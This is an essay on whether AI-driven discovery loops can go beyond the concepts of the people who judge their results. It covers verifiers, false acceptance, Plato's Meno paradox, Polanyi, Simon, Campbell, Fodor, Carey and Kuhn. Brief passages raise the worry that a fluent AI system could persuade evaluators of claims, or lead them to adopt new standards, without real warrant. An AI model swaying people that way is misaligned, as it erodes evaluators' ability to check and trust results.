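# Whether discovery with AI can go beyond the concepts of the people who evaluate it

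## What it means for a discovery to go beyond the evaluator's concepts

Discovery with AI is the use of computer systems to propose proofs, molecules, designs or hypotheses, which people then accept or reject. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) traces the idea to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which looked for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Most of today's systems are based on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems had been solved with AI since September.

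Someone has to decide what counts as a success in discovery with AI, and that person brings their own concepts and beliefs to the work. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the results can go beyond those concepts and beliefs. Some hold that they never can, while others think that they can and that a few already have. Part of the disagreement is substantive, and part comes from people meaning different things by "going beyond".

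### The discovery loop

A *discovery loop* is a cycle in which an AI system generates candidates and a person, or a test the person trusts, accepts or rejects them. The *evaluator* is the person or group whose acceptance decides whether an output counts as a discovery. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) divide the cycle into four steps. The system generates a batch of candidates, a verifier passes or fails each one, the passes accumulate in an archive, and the system retrains on that archive, which changes what it is likely to propose next. Many loops skip the retraining. Instead, the system may receive its earlier successes and failures as part of the next request, or a scientist may look over the latest results and ask a better question.

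The verifier varies a good deal. In mathematics it may be a *proof checker*, a program such as Lean that confirms that every step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms. In chemistry it may be a laboratory assay. For a hypothesis about why some economies grow faster than others, it is often just a reader who judges whether the idea is convincing. Any of these can reject a good candidate, and most can accept a bad one, which is called *false acceptance*. In a loop, false acceptance does more damage than a single mistake would, because the wrong result shapes later rounds.

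Even when a machine does all the checking, people make the decisions around it, including which question to ask. A field may have thousands of drug candidates it could test. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that choosing among them is a judgement about what people care about, which even a perfect model could not settle for them.

People also choose the test. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone has to decide whether the statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI discovery has advanced fastest where the test is formal, automatic and takes few resources to run, and that in those fields the test comes from outside the system.

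Someone then has to interpret the result. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, the philosopher Champion describes a study in which the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial, partly from their mug shots. The model had picked up a pattern in the faces that the known factors did not cover, but its output did not include a description of the pattern. So the economists showed lay annotators pairs of synthetic faces, nearly identical except that one had a much higher predicted chance of detention, and asked what differed. The annotators described the differences with terms such as "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

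### What the evaluator brings, and what she can gain

The *prior framework* is the set of concepts, background beliefs and standards of evidence that the evaluator had before the loop began. Cao and Yang use a similar notion, a "frame", made up of a conceptual vocabulary, a space of admissible solutions and criteria of success. The prior framework includes beliefs as well as concepts because a person can have every concept she needs to state a claim and still be sure that the claim is false.

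*Advance endorsement* is the evaluator's acceptance of a claim or argument shown to her before the loop has supplied any evidence for it. If she were shown the result the day before the work started, she might accept it, be indifferent, reject it, or not understand it. In practice, evaluators are rarely asked in advance, and asking them afterward is unreliable because people who have seen a result tend to remember having half expected it.

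Discovery requires more than a change of mind. A fluent system could persuade an evaluator of a claim she would have denied last week, and the claim could even be true. But if she believes it only because the system persuaded her, she has discovered nothing. She lacks *warrant*, which is whatever makes a belief well supported and not merely true by luck or accepted by persuasion. A multiplication or a clinical trial can supply warrant.

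*Understanding* a result also requires grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, extend it and use its ideas elsewhere. Heidari and Mohseni separate "verified" findings, whose correctness a community has checked by methods it accepts, from "understood" ones, which its members can also explain, defend and contest. Medical treatments can be verified without being fully understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium without one.

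### Three grades of result

An *unforeseen* result is one that the evaluator would not have found but can state and check with existing concepts. Suppose that someone cannot factor 8,633. Trying primes in order by hand, she would have to test all 24 below its square root, because the only one that divides it, 89, is the last. If somebody tells her that the answer is 89 × 97, she can check it by multiplying.

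The evaluator has learned something true that she did not find herself, and she has warrant for it. But she already had the concepts of factor and product and knew how to test the claim. If someone had given her the claim a day earlier, she would have done the same multiplication and agreed. The example therefore lies inside her framework and cannot settle whether a loop can go beyond an evaluator's framework. It does show that checking can be much easier than finding. A loop that factored a thousand-digit number would be far more useful, but its result would belong to the same grade.

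*A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026), a physics paper, grades AI contributions on a nine-step scale. On the lower five steps, the human already has a path to the solution and the AI speeds up the work. On the upper four, the human had found no viable path before using the AI. A result could reach the top of this scale without going beyond the evaluator's concepts, because a person who had no route to an answer may still have every concept needed to judge it.

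An *initially rejected* result is one that the evaluator can state but would have denied or ignored if asked beforehand. Champion's example comes from quantum optics. In 2017 the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues published the results of a computer search through arrangements of crystals, beam splitters and prisms. The search looked for ways to entangle photons (link them so that they share a single quantum state) in as many dimensions as possible. It could use two crystals, and the physicists thought that each produced pairs entangled in three dimensions, so they expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9. The search found a design that reached ten. When the physicists analyzed it, they found that they had overlooked an extra event, in which the two crystals fire together and the photons' paths combine.

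In that case, the physicists kept their concepts and standards of evidence, and used those standards to reject a belief they had held. Discoveries may be ignored more often than they are denied. Jedlička cites Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance as a discovery that came before the prevailing concepts could accommodate it. Mendel's work was in print, but as Deryugina notes, biologists largely overlooked it until its rediscovery in 1900.

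A *concept-extending* result is one that nobody can state or explain without concepts the evaluator did not have. For example, a person who knows only the counting numbers cannot yet understand "3 − 5 = −2" well enough to disbelieve it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in the lecture notes *Creativity identified with transformation*, made a similar distinction when she said that the rules that yield familiar ideas can also describe or produce a merely novel idea, but not a genuinely original one.

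Cao and Yang give a stricter test of whether a new concept extends the old ones. Over a family of problems, the concept must shorten the solutions by more than the length of its definition. It must also allow a search of the same size to solve some problems that it could not solve before. Under this test, a concept might be definable in old terms and still count as an extension, because the test depends on what a limited search can find.

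A result need not pass through the grades in order. Champion, whose categories of "deep ignorance" (never having considered a truth), "surprise" and "conceptual change" are close to the three above, points out that a new concept need not surprise anyone. The grades also don't cover everything in a framework, since standards of evidence change too. Heidari and Mohseni recall that after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than any person could survey, mathematicians argued about whether the theorem had a proof or the computer had merely shown it to be true. They disagreed about what counts as warrant, and it is harder to say what would warrant taking one side of that dispute over the other.

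### The claim and the argument for it

Most results consist of a claim and an argument for it, and the two can belong to different grades. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so the conclusion of the proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude in November 2026 surprised nobody. But they expected to spend months extracting insight from the proof's 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

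The quantum-optics design is the opposite case. The physicists would have denied its claim, but the technique behind it was known. Wang, Zou and Mandel had introduced it in 1991, and others had used it in spectroscopy and imaging. It is not clear whether this made the argument familiar, because Krenn and colleagues hold that the design rests on a new concept, which they named entanglement by path identity and applied to other set-ups. Reasonable people could disagree about whether using a known technique in a new place, and naming it there, makes a new concept. Many disputes about what AI has discovered depend on questions of this kind.

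### The two claims in dispute

Sceptics claim that a discovery loop can identify only what its evaluator could already recognise, because the evaluator's question, test and reading decide which proposals survive, and all three come from the evaluator's existing framework. A program that printed random letters would eventually print a correct proof of some open conjecture, but a person would have to pick it out. On this view, an AI system is a far better-aimed version of that program. Cao and Yang hold that the novelty current systems produce stays within the problem space and tests that people supplied, and that today's tests may fail to detect the worth of a new concept. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* gives a popular version, crediting the philosopher Emily Sullivan with the view that a model's predictions need a strong link to established knowledge. An earlier version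 is Plato's paradox about how anyone could search for what they do not know.

The opposing claim is that a loop can give evaluators well-supported results that they would have rejected, or could not have framed, at the outset. Its defenders rely mainly on the test, because a measurement's result doesn't depend on what the evaluator expected and so can support a candidate she would have thrown away. Stephen Wolfram recalls in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* that in 1981 he ran all the rules of a certain simple kind on a computer, expecting them to behave simply, and found one, rule 30, whose behaviour he had never imagined. Champion adds that building existing concepts into a system need not stop the system from changing them, since people can identify a thing long before they understand it. A seismologist, for example, can label a tremor as an aftershock without knowing how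 aftershocks depend on the main shock. Evaluators' frameworks also change, because each result an evaluator accepts becomes part of what she judges the next one by.

### New knowledge and new concepts

Popular versions of this debate often ask whether AI can "create new knowledge", but the phrase is ambiguous. The blogger Masley asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and the answer was roughly half a billion. If knowledge is justified true belief, a traditional though contested definition, then Masley learned something that probably nobody had known before, though he could have learned it just as well from a couple of web searches. New knowledge in this sense is easy to produce, and nearly all of it is unforeseen without going beyond the evaluator's concepts.

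Masley suspects that people who say AI can't produce new knowledge really mean that it can't produce new concepts. Masley partly agrees with them about concepts, finding it hard to imagine that a model trained on text without any hint of negative numbers would invent them. One reader of the essay replied that humans didn't invent negative numbers all at once either, but developed the idea in pieces over a long time, from unclear beginnings. If that is right, human discovery would also fail a test that required concepts with no precursors.

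### Evidence that could bear on the question

Philosophical argument could show that certain kinds of loop can never exceed a framework, and then no case history would matter. It could also show that such arguments fail, which would leave the possibility open but not establish how often it happens. Mathematical models are more specific. *NOVA* starts from a set of valid results and works out when a loop will reach them, what resources that takes, and how much false acceptance occurs along the way. But the set of valid results is fixed from the start, so a model like this applies mainly to unforeseen results and reveals little about an evaluator who acquires new concepts.

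Models cannot refute the sceptical claim for that grade, but a single actual proof or experimental finding would do so if experts had denied the result and it then passed a test they trusted, at least if "could already recognise" means "would have endorsed". Such a case is difficult to document, because someone must have recorded what the experts believed beforehand. Concept-extending results need a different sort of evidence. According to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, the best chess engines often play in ways too far beyond human play for people to follow fully. If researchers can extract an idea from such an engine, teach it to strong players, and find that the players use it correctly in new positions, then the idea has entered a human framework. If the teaching fails, the idea may be beyond people, or the lesson may have been poor.

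Studies of evaluators can measure how often people discard good ideas for being unfamiliar and how often they accept bad ones that sound right. Together, these rates indicate how much a discovery process is likely to lose by relying on a human judge.

Another possible test is to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it arrives at what people discovered afterwards. Deryugina doubts that it would get far, because a model limited to knowledge from before 1900 would lack the solid-state physics needed even to pose the problem that led to the transistor. A success would still be strong evidence, because the concepts of the time are on record and later history shows which discoveries were correct. A failure would be harder to interpret, since physicists after 1900 had new instruments and measurements as well as new concepts, and the model would have none of them.

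## The argument that we can find only what we can already recognise

The sceptical claim about discovery loops has a precursor in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 385 BC. After Socrates and Meno fail to say what virtue is, Socrates proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno objects (80d), asking how Socrates will look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he will know, if he happens to come across it, that it is the thing he did not know.

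Socrates restates the objection as a dilemma (80e). Nobody can look for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he doesn't know, because he does not know what to look for. This version leaves out Meno's worry about recognising the answer, which is the part of the objection that matters most for AI. A machine can start a search by producing a thousand candidates overnight, but someone still has to tell which of them, if any, is right.

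Plato's own answer is that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, Socrates questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and asks how long the sides must be to double its area. The boy says four feet, which gives 16 square feet when he needs 8. He tries three feet, gets 9, and admits he is stuck. Socrates then adds three more squares of the same size to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a 4-square-foot square in half, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, or 8 square feet. The boy agrees that the diagonal is the side they wanted.

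Plato's theory of recollection explains how we could recognise an answer, but only by supposing that we had met it before, so the answer would not be new. Taken literally, the theory supports the sceptic's claim that we can find only what we can already recognise. Hardly anyone now accepts the theory, but the paradox remains.

### Polanyi's foreknowledge

According to Mullins, in *An Introduction to the Wesleyan Lectures*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi took up the paradox in lectures in 1962 but was not confident in his solution until 1965. His argument in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the commonplace that research begins with a problem, and that to see a problem is to see something hidden. If all knowledge were explicit, meaning that people could clearly state whatever they knew, then a person who could state the answer would have no problem, and a person who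 could not would have nothing to look for. Yet people have been solving hard problems for thousands of years, so Polanyi concludes that we can know important things that we cannot tell.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi points out that we can pick a familiar face out of a million without being able to say how. He called this tacit knowing. Similarly, a cyclist who starts to topple steers into a curve, and the right radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but nobody learns to ride by memorising the formula. For Polanyi, a scientist's sense that a problem is promising is the same kind of ability. In *Commitment to Science* (1964), he describes a problem as a partial grasp of a hidden pattern and says the searcher can feel the rest of it getting closer. His eventual answer, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, was that a "gradient of deepening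 coherence" guides researchers on where to start, which way to turn and when to stop.

This explains how people can search in a particular direction before they know what they will find. It is less convincing as evidence that the feeling is knowledge. Polanyi cites the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for 140 years before Newton that the Earth really went round the Sun. They were right, but plenty of people have felt the same conviction about theories that failed, and they appear less often in histories of science. Polanyi did not claim much reliability for intuition. He compared it to a way of guessing at roulette that beats chance by ten per cent, which would be worth millions but would still often lose.

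### A test and a generator

Bradie (1974) replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that the paradox can be resolved without tacit knowing, because half of the dilemma is false. Someone can know what she is looking for and still have a problem. Bradie's example is a mathematician trying to refute Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. She knows she is looking for an even number greater than 2 that is not such a sum, but she does not know where to find one or whether one exists.

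Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, thought that Bradie was right but had not explained why the example works. In *Discussion* (1977), a note first published in 1976, Simon tried to explain this by saying that a person has a well-defined problem whenever she has one mechanical procedure for generating candidates and another for testing them. Turner, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science* (1989), describes how this applies to Goldbach's conjecture. One routine generates even numbers, another generates sums of two primes, and a third judges whether two numbers are equal. A solution would be an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes.

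A mathematician can easily test whether 28 refutes Goldbach's conjecture by subtracting each smaller prime in turn and checking whether the result is prime. Subtracting 2 gives 26 and subtracting 3 gives 25, neither of which is prime, but subtracting 5 gives 23, which is, so 28 does not refute the conjecture. The test always ends, because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number being tested. She can therefore describe a solution before she has one, and recognise it from that description. Simon, borrowing from the computer scientist John McCarthy, defined a solution as the object that satisfies a given test.

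By 2014, Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the search for an exception will never succeed, and Turner suggests that Polanyi could therefore have replied that an insoluble problem is not a problem. This reply would not have helped him much, because factoring 8,633 has the same structure and certainly has a solution.

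Simon's reply refutes the claim that nobody could have a problem without tacit knowledge, but it does not show that people make discoveries without it. Turner observes that many different programs could reproduce the same performance, so a program that solves a problem by generating and testing is weak evidence that a person solved it the same way.

### What the slave boy could test

Turner also returns to Plato's example and argues that the boy had no test for the question Socrates put to him, or he would have seen at once that four feet was wrong. But the boy could multiply, add and notice when two numbers disagreed. Socrates arranged these smaller abilities into a procedure for measuring squares, and the boy's arithmetic then contradicted his answer. On Turner's reading, Socrates taught the boy this procedure and a way of picturing area as a number of smaller squares, rather than only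 drawing out opinions the boy already had.

The boy already knew his arithmetic the day before he met Socrates, yet he would have answered "four feet" with complete confidence. He gave up that belief because it failed a standard he already held, and he came away with a new way of judging answers about area. Turner allows that Polanyi might see tacit knowledge at work here, because the boy accepted the procedure as valid and did not merely obey it. A programmer could try to model that acceptance and a critic could point to something the model left out, but Turner doubts that the exchange would ever end. But whatever went on in the boy's mind, he could confirm the result himself by counting the halves.

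### The sceptical argument in full

The sceptic about AI can now put the case in four lines.

1. A discovery loop keeps only what the evaluator accepts.
2. The evaluator accepts only what meets standards she already holds.
3. Those standards belong to her prior framework.
4. So nothing that the loop keeps goes beyond her prior framework.

That the loop keeps only what she accepts is close to true by definition. But she can accept things without looking at them. A mathematician who trusts Lean has committed herself to every theorem that Lean will ever pass, including some that she would bet against today. A chemist who trusts an assay has done the same with compounds. What they accept in advance is a procedure, and its verdicts depend on the axioms or on the bacteria in the dish. (A false acceptance can also go beyond her framework, though in a way that nobody wants.)

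The standards also come from the prior framework, at least at the start, but the framework does not by itself determine which results meet them. A chemist may choose the rule "prefer the compound that stops the bacteria at the lowest dose", but the bacteria determine which compound that is.

To reach the conclusion, the sceptic needs a premise that the numbered lines leave out: whatever meets an evaluator's standard is something she could have endorsed in advance. If "could have endorsed" means that she would have accepted the bare claim had someone shown it to her, then the slave boy and the physicists in Champion's quantum-optics case are counterexamples.

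Suppose instead that a claim is inside an evaluator's framework if she would have accepted it when shown all the evidence. An experiment produces no evidence until somebody runs it. The sceptic has a better case in mathematics, because the evidence for a theorem is its proof, which a patient mathematician could have checked before the discovery as well as after it. But then the evaluator's framework contains everything that follows from the axioms she accepts, including theorems she would deny before seeing the proof. On this reading the sceptic's conclusion is true for mathematics, but the limit it sets should not worry anyone, because a discovery loop could overturn half of what she believes about numbers without leaving her framework.

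The sceptic can make a narrower claim, that nobody can write a test describing a result that requires a concept they lack. A mathematician looking for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, needs the concepts "even", "prime" and "sum" to write the test. The claim seems right, but a test can identify something that works without describing why it works. An assay might pick out a compound that kills bacteria by a mechanism nobody has conceived of, and the chemist would have a success she could not explain. Whether she could then acquire the missing concept depends on how people acquire concepts at all, which is a separate argument.

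### Whether the standards can change

The argument's remaining claim, that the evaluator accepts only what meets standards she already holds, is ambiguous about time. If it means the standards she holds when she accepts a result, it is nearly trivial. The sceptic needs it to mean the standards she held before the loop began, but a loop may run for months, and her standards may change in that time.

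Polanyi raised this problem about human discovery in his 1965 lecture *The Creative Imagination*, where he asks on what grounds we can change our grounds. Copernicus objected to Ptolemy's astronomy because it departed from steady circular motion, but his follower Kepler gave up circles altogether. Polanyi writes that the Copernican system had implications so far beyond its inventor that, "had they been shown to him, he would have rejected them". So although Polanyi argued that discoverers have foreknowledge of their discoveries, he did not think they would necessarily endorse in advance what those discoveries led to.

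His explanation is that a scientist deliberately sets out to solve a problem, and the solution that comes to mind may bring new standards of coherence with it. The scientist adopts these standards by affirming the solution, and people can put them into words only afterwards. This may well be how it feels, but it is a worrying account of what justifies a result, because a result that brings the standard used to judge it could just as easily be a seductive mistake. An AI system that wrote well enough could presumably get its readers to adopt all sorts of standards in this way.

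Kepler's best circular theory of Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon, and he trusted Brahe enough to give up circular orbits. He used one standard he had always held, agreement with careful measurement, to reject another. An evaluator can do this repeatedly, replacing one standard while relying on the rest, until she may hold few of the standards she started with. She is justified in making each replacement, and none requires her to step outside everything she believes.

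It doesn't always happen, though. Turner repeats a joke by the statistician David Freedman, who imagines a statistics department in Prague in 1600. Kepler enrols and learns least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total of squared errors. He fits the best circle to the orbit of Mars, adds a special correction for the one observation that won't fit, publishes, and looks no further. Something similar happened in the study of heredity, where the inventors of these methods settled for a time on correlations between relatives. One of them, Karl Pearson, is said never to have accepted Mendel's theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour replied to Freedman that Newton's physics would have corrected Kepler's mistake, because Newton derived elliptical orbits from the law of gravitation.

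Turner concludes that the search procedure alone does not explain the rescue. Scientists typically revise their starting assumptions by borrowing ideas from another tradition, and a model of discovery has to explain this borrowing. For AI this is a more serious limit than anything in the four-line argument. A loop with a single test and enough freedom to patch its hypotheses could go on improving circles for ever. Its evaluator would probably need evidence from a new instrument or ideas from a neighbouring field before she doubted the test. A language model trained on the literature of every field might supply some of those ideas itself, though somebody would still have to take them seriously.

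### Where Simon's reply runs out

Simon's reply assumes that the searcher has a test for recognising a solution. He knew that searchers often lack one, and in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) he discussed an architect designing a house. A well-structured problem has a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The client who wants a house has neither. She may not know that she cares about privacy until she sees a sketch with a glass wall. Simon thought that the architect works on one manageable piece at a time, and that each piece brings up further requirements from the architect's memory or from the client, so the problem is well structured in its parts and ill structured as a whole. He saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem and thought that a program could work as the architect does.

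That may be so, but a program that works like this needs a person to say which requirements matter, and so does much of science. Polanyi thought that there were no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution to a scientific problem. He overstated it, since a proof checker applies very firm rules, but he was right about questions such as why some economies grow faster than others. For these questions the sceptical argument is much stronger again. When the only test is whether the reader finds an idea convincing, meeting her standard is nearly the same as being something she would have endorsed, because an idea that strikes her as absurd fails immediately and no measurement can overrule her. What she reads can also change her standards most easily on these problems, and it is hardest to tell whether she has learned something or only been persuaded.

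Even when a test is available, someone has to choose it. Polanyi describes the Copernican system as far more complicated than Ptolemy's, "a veritable jungle of ad hoc assumptions". If he is right, and an astronomer in 1543 had set up a discovery loop to keep the simplest system that matched the planetary tables, the loop would have rejected the Copernican system. The physics that eventually settled the matter came more than a century later, so the astronomer could not have chosen it as a better test.

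Sometimes the obvious candidates cannot be tested at all. The twin prime conjecture holds that there is no last pair of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A counterexample would be the last such pair, but checking larger numbers could never confirm that a pair was the last. Only a proof could. Mathematicians can still use Simon's scheme by searching for proofs instead of numbers, but this changes both the candidates and the test, and the scheme gives no method for making that change.

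The other gap concerns the generator. A list of every possible candidate is useless if the right one is a trillion places down, so something has to guide the search. Simon expected that guidance to be rules of thumb that a researcher could write out, and he and Allen Newell wrote in 1976 that there was "no mystery where the information that guided the search came from". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that later systems support Simon's view of the test and the generator but not of the rules of thumb. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, neural networks trained on expert games and on games against itself select which moves to consider, while the rules of Go determine the winner. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems from some 80 million formal statements, with Lean checking each proof. The guidance in both systems came from training, but nobody can state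 what it is.

Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test moved the tacit part of discovery without removing it. Two of the four work for the company that sells the memory design their paper promotes, but this finding does not rely on the design. The conclusion is awkward for Simon and, less obviously, for the sceptic. Polanyi thought the discoverer made the judgements that cannot be put into words. In these systems the network makes them, and they do not depend on the particular evaluator's concepts. A loop of this kind therefore depends on more than the evaluator's framework. The drawback is that the network's judgement determines which candidates are tested, so a good idea can be lost without anyone having rejected it.

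### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different way out of the paradox in his 1960 paper *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He held that every real gain in knowledge comes from a process that, like natural selection, produces variations, selects among them consistently, and preserves and reproduces the selected ones. "Blind" means that a variation is no more likely to appear because it would succeed, though some variations may be more likely than others. On this account, the searcher needs no foreknowledge, because any search beyond what is already known must be blind, and any apparent foresight must come from earlier rounds of blind search.

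In evolution nothing has to recognise a good wing, because the birds that have one leave more offspring. Thinkers do select among their ideas, but Campbell treated their criteria as substitutes for direct contact with the world, much as sight lets an animal detect a cliff without walking off it. These criteria are products of past selection and can be wrong. If an evaluator's prior framework is a collection of such criteria, the loop to worry about is one in which they do all the selecting and no experiment or proof checker can overrule them.

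The usual objection to accounts like Campbell's, made by Paul Thagard in 1980 and Robert Sternberg in 1998, is that scientists do not search blindly. They use what they know to frame hypotheses that solve a particular problem, so they find good ones far more often than a blind process would. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step offers 20 choices, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, too many for a blind search to get through. Today's AI systems find proofs because training guides their search.

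Campbell replied that the guidance counts as knowledge already gained, so blindness is needed only for whatever the guidance leaves open. This is fair for AlphaGo, whose judgement came from millions of earlier trials. But it makes the theory very hard to refute, since a defender can credit any inspired guess to some earlier blind search that nobody observed. It also overlooks the possibility that guidance learned on old problems may mislead on a new one, which matters a good deal for language models. A model trained on human writing should be good at proposing the kinds of ideas people have had before, but for the same reason it may be worse than chance at proposing new kinds.

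Campbell's critics attacked his account of where candidates come from. His account of selection survives, since a test works the same way whether the idea came from a blind guess or a well-trained one. But the objection does show that anyone who builds a loop has to choose how many tests to run on candidates that the system's own guidance rates poorly. If the loop tests none of them, its results will never show where that guidance is wrong.

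## The argument that new concepts must be built from old ones

If a chemist's assay picks out a drug with an unknown mechanism, she may need a concept that nobody has yet to explain why the drug works. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), and again in a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget published as a book in 1980, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that she could never learn such a concept. If he was right, no discovery loop could teach its evaluator a concept-extending result, however good its test was, and no university could teach one to its students.

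### Fodor's argument

A 2013 post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language illustrates the argument with a card game. A player has to pick out the cards that are "miv", and she gets a cookie when she is right and a bolt of lightning when she is wrong. Suppose a card is miv if it is red or round. She guesses that miv cards are the red ones until a round blue card proves her wrong. After a few more mistakes she tries "red or round" and is right every time. She has learned from the cookies and lightning that "miv" means red or round, but she could make that guess only because she already had the concept.

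Fodor called this process belief fixation. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe it in statistical terms. A learner spreads her confidence over a set of hypotheses. Evidence shifts confidence among them but never adds a new one. The same holds for training a neural network, because its architecture fixes in advance every setting that training could reach.

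Fodor reviewed the argument at a 2005 symposium, transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). The original argument had three steps. Learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it. Nobody can learn a basic concept (one not made of simpler concepts) this way, because the learner would already need the concept to state the hypothesis. And most concepts are basic. Fodor concluded that people do not learn most of their concepts, notoriously including *carburetor*.

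Critics mostly attacked the claim that most concepts are basic, so Fodor dropped it. In the revised version, anyone who can think about a property has the concept of that property. A learner who tests the hypothesis that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" has to think about being an unmarried man, so she already has the concept of a bachelor. On this version, nobody learns any concept, even one with a plain definition.

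On this argument, an evaluator facing an unfamiliar output either could already express the result, in which case it did not extend her concepts, or cannot learn to express it. Fodor did allow that people might acquire concepts without learning them, by something like the imprinting of young birds. But learning, for Fodor, requires evidence that supports the content of what the learner acquires, so someone who got the concept of a carburettor from a knock on the head would not have learned it. An evaluator who picked up a concept from an AI system in some such way would have no reason to trust it.

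### Placeholders

Most people find Fodor's conclusion absurd, and in 1981 he wrote that he was not convinced of it himself. It is harder to say which step of his argument is wrong. The psychologist Susan Carey answers him in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) with a detailed account of how children learn to count.

American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three" means no more to them than "a, b, c". They work out what "one" means, then seven to nine months later "two", and then "three" and "four". At about three and a half they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to a set. They infer that this holds for every word on the list, and can then use "seven". Carey argues that nothing they started with could represent seven, because infants can keep exact track of only three or four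 objects, and their sense of larger quantities is too imprecise to tell 10 from 11.

Carey calls the memorised list a placeholder. The child knows how its symbols relate to each other before she knows what they stand for, and she fills in the meaning later by analogy and guesswork. Carey thinks scientists do this too. Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun did to make the planets move, and filled in the details by comparing it with light and magnetism. Schoolchildren do it with the formula "density equals weight divided by volume", which they meet when they still have a single muddled notion of heaviness. A child with that notion will say that a grain of rice weighs nothing. Weighing fifty grains together can show her that each one must weigh something.

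Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, defended Fodor by arguing that analogy can bring a concept into use only if the mind already had the power to express it. A child who learns the number seven by analogy must be able to think "each word stands for one more than the word before", and anyone who can think that already has the means to express seven. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, also doubts that children build number concepts the way Carey describes. Carey answered Rey in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014). In a passage that Rule and Piantadosi quote, Carey calls possession in Rey's sense "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody denied that people have the potential to acquire the concepts they do acquire.

 

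Carey has the stronger argument on the point that matters to an evaluator. A two-year-old may in some sense have everything she needs to express the concept of seven, but she can't yet endorse or deny a claim about it. If an adult evaluator is in the same position with an AI system's result, then the result goes beyond the concepts she could use, whatever philosophers call the change.

Rule and Piantadosi explain how this can happen without contradicting Fodor's logic. They think that the human mind, like any general-purpose computer, could express every possible computation if it had unlimited time and memory, so nobody can learn to express more *in principle*. But memory is limited. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express a concept that takes six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the concept with the two names, and it can then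 test a hypothesis that it could not have stated before.

They also argue that people possess concepts by degrees. To produce the text of *The Hobbit*, a word processor with ordinary keys needs about 587,000 bits of information from the typist. One with an unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters needs only about 57 bits, enough to put the chapters in order. Similarly, an evaluator is close to having a new concept if a short explanation would teach it to her. Her existing concepts can also leave her further away than if she had none, since a habit of thinking in Newtonian terms may make relativity take more information to learn than to state. Nobody can yet measure these quantities for a real concept, so the proposal helps to clarify the idea but is of little practical use as a method.

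In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) describes learners that draw their hypotheses at random. Such a learner may come up with an idea once and, unless it labels the idea, not come up with it again for a very long time, so it hardly had the idea beforehand. In a discovery loop, the AI system draws the hypotheses and the evaluator receives them already labeled. She does not have to come up with an idea herself, but she does have to understand it.

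### Kuhn and Davidson on translation

The children Carey studied learn number words from adults who already use them correctly. An evaluator may have nobody to ask about a new concept except the system that produced it, and its words may mislead her. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that successive theories can be "incommensurable", a term borrowed from mathematics, as Kuhn recalled twenty years later in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*. They meant that no neutral vocabulary can express both theories, because words such as "force" and "mass" change their meaning from one to the next. Ptolemy's followers, for example, counted the Sun and Moon as planets and the Earth as the body they circled, so "the Earth is a planet" sounded to them like a confusion about words.

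A language model will tend to express a new idea in old words. An evaluator will read those words in their old senses, so she could reject a true output. According to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), Kuhn's remedy was for scientists on either side of a revolution to treat each other as speakers of different languages and learn to translate.

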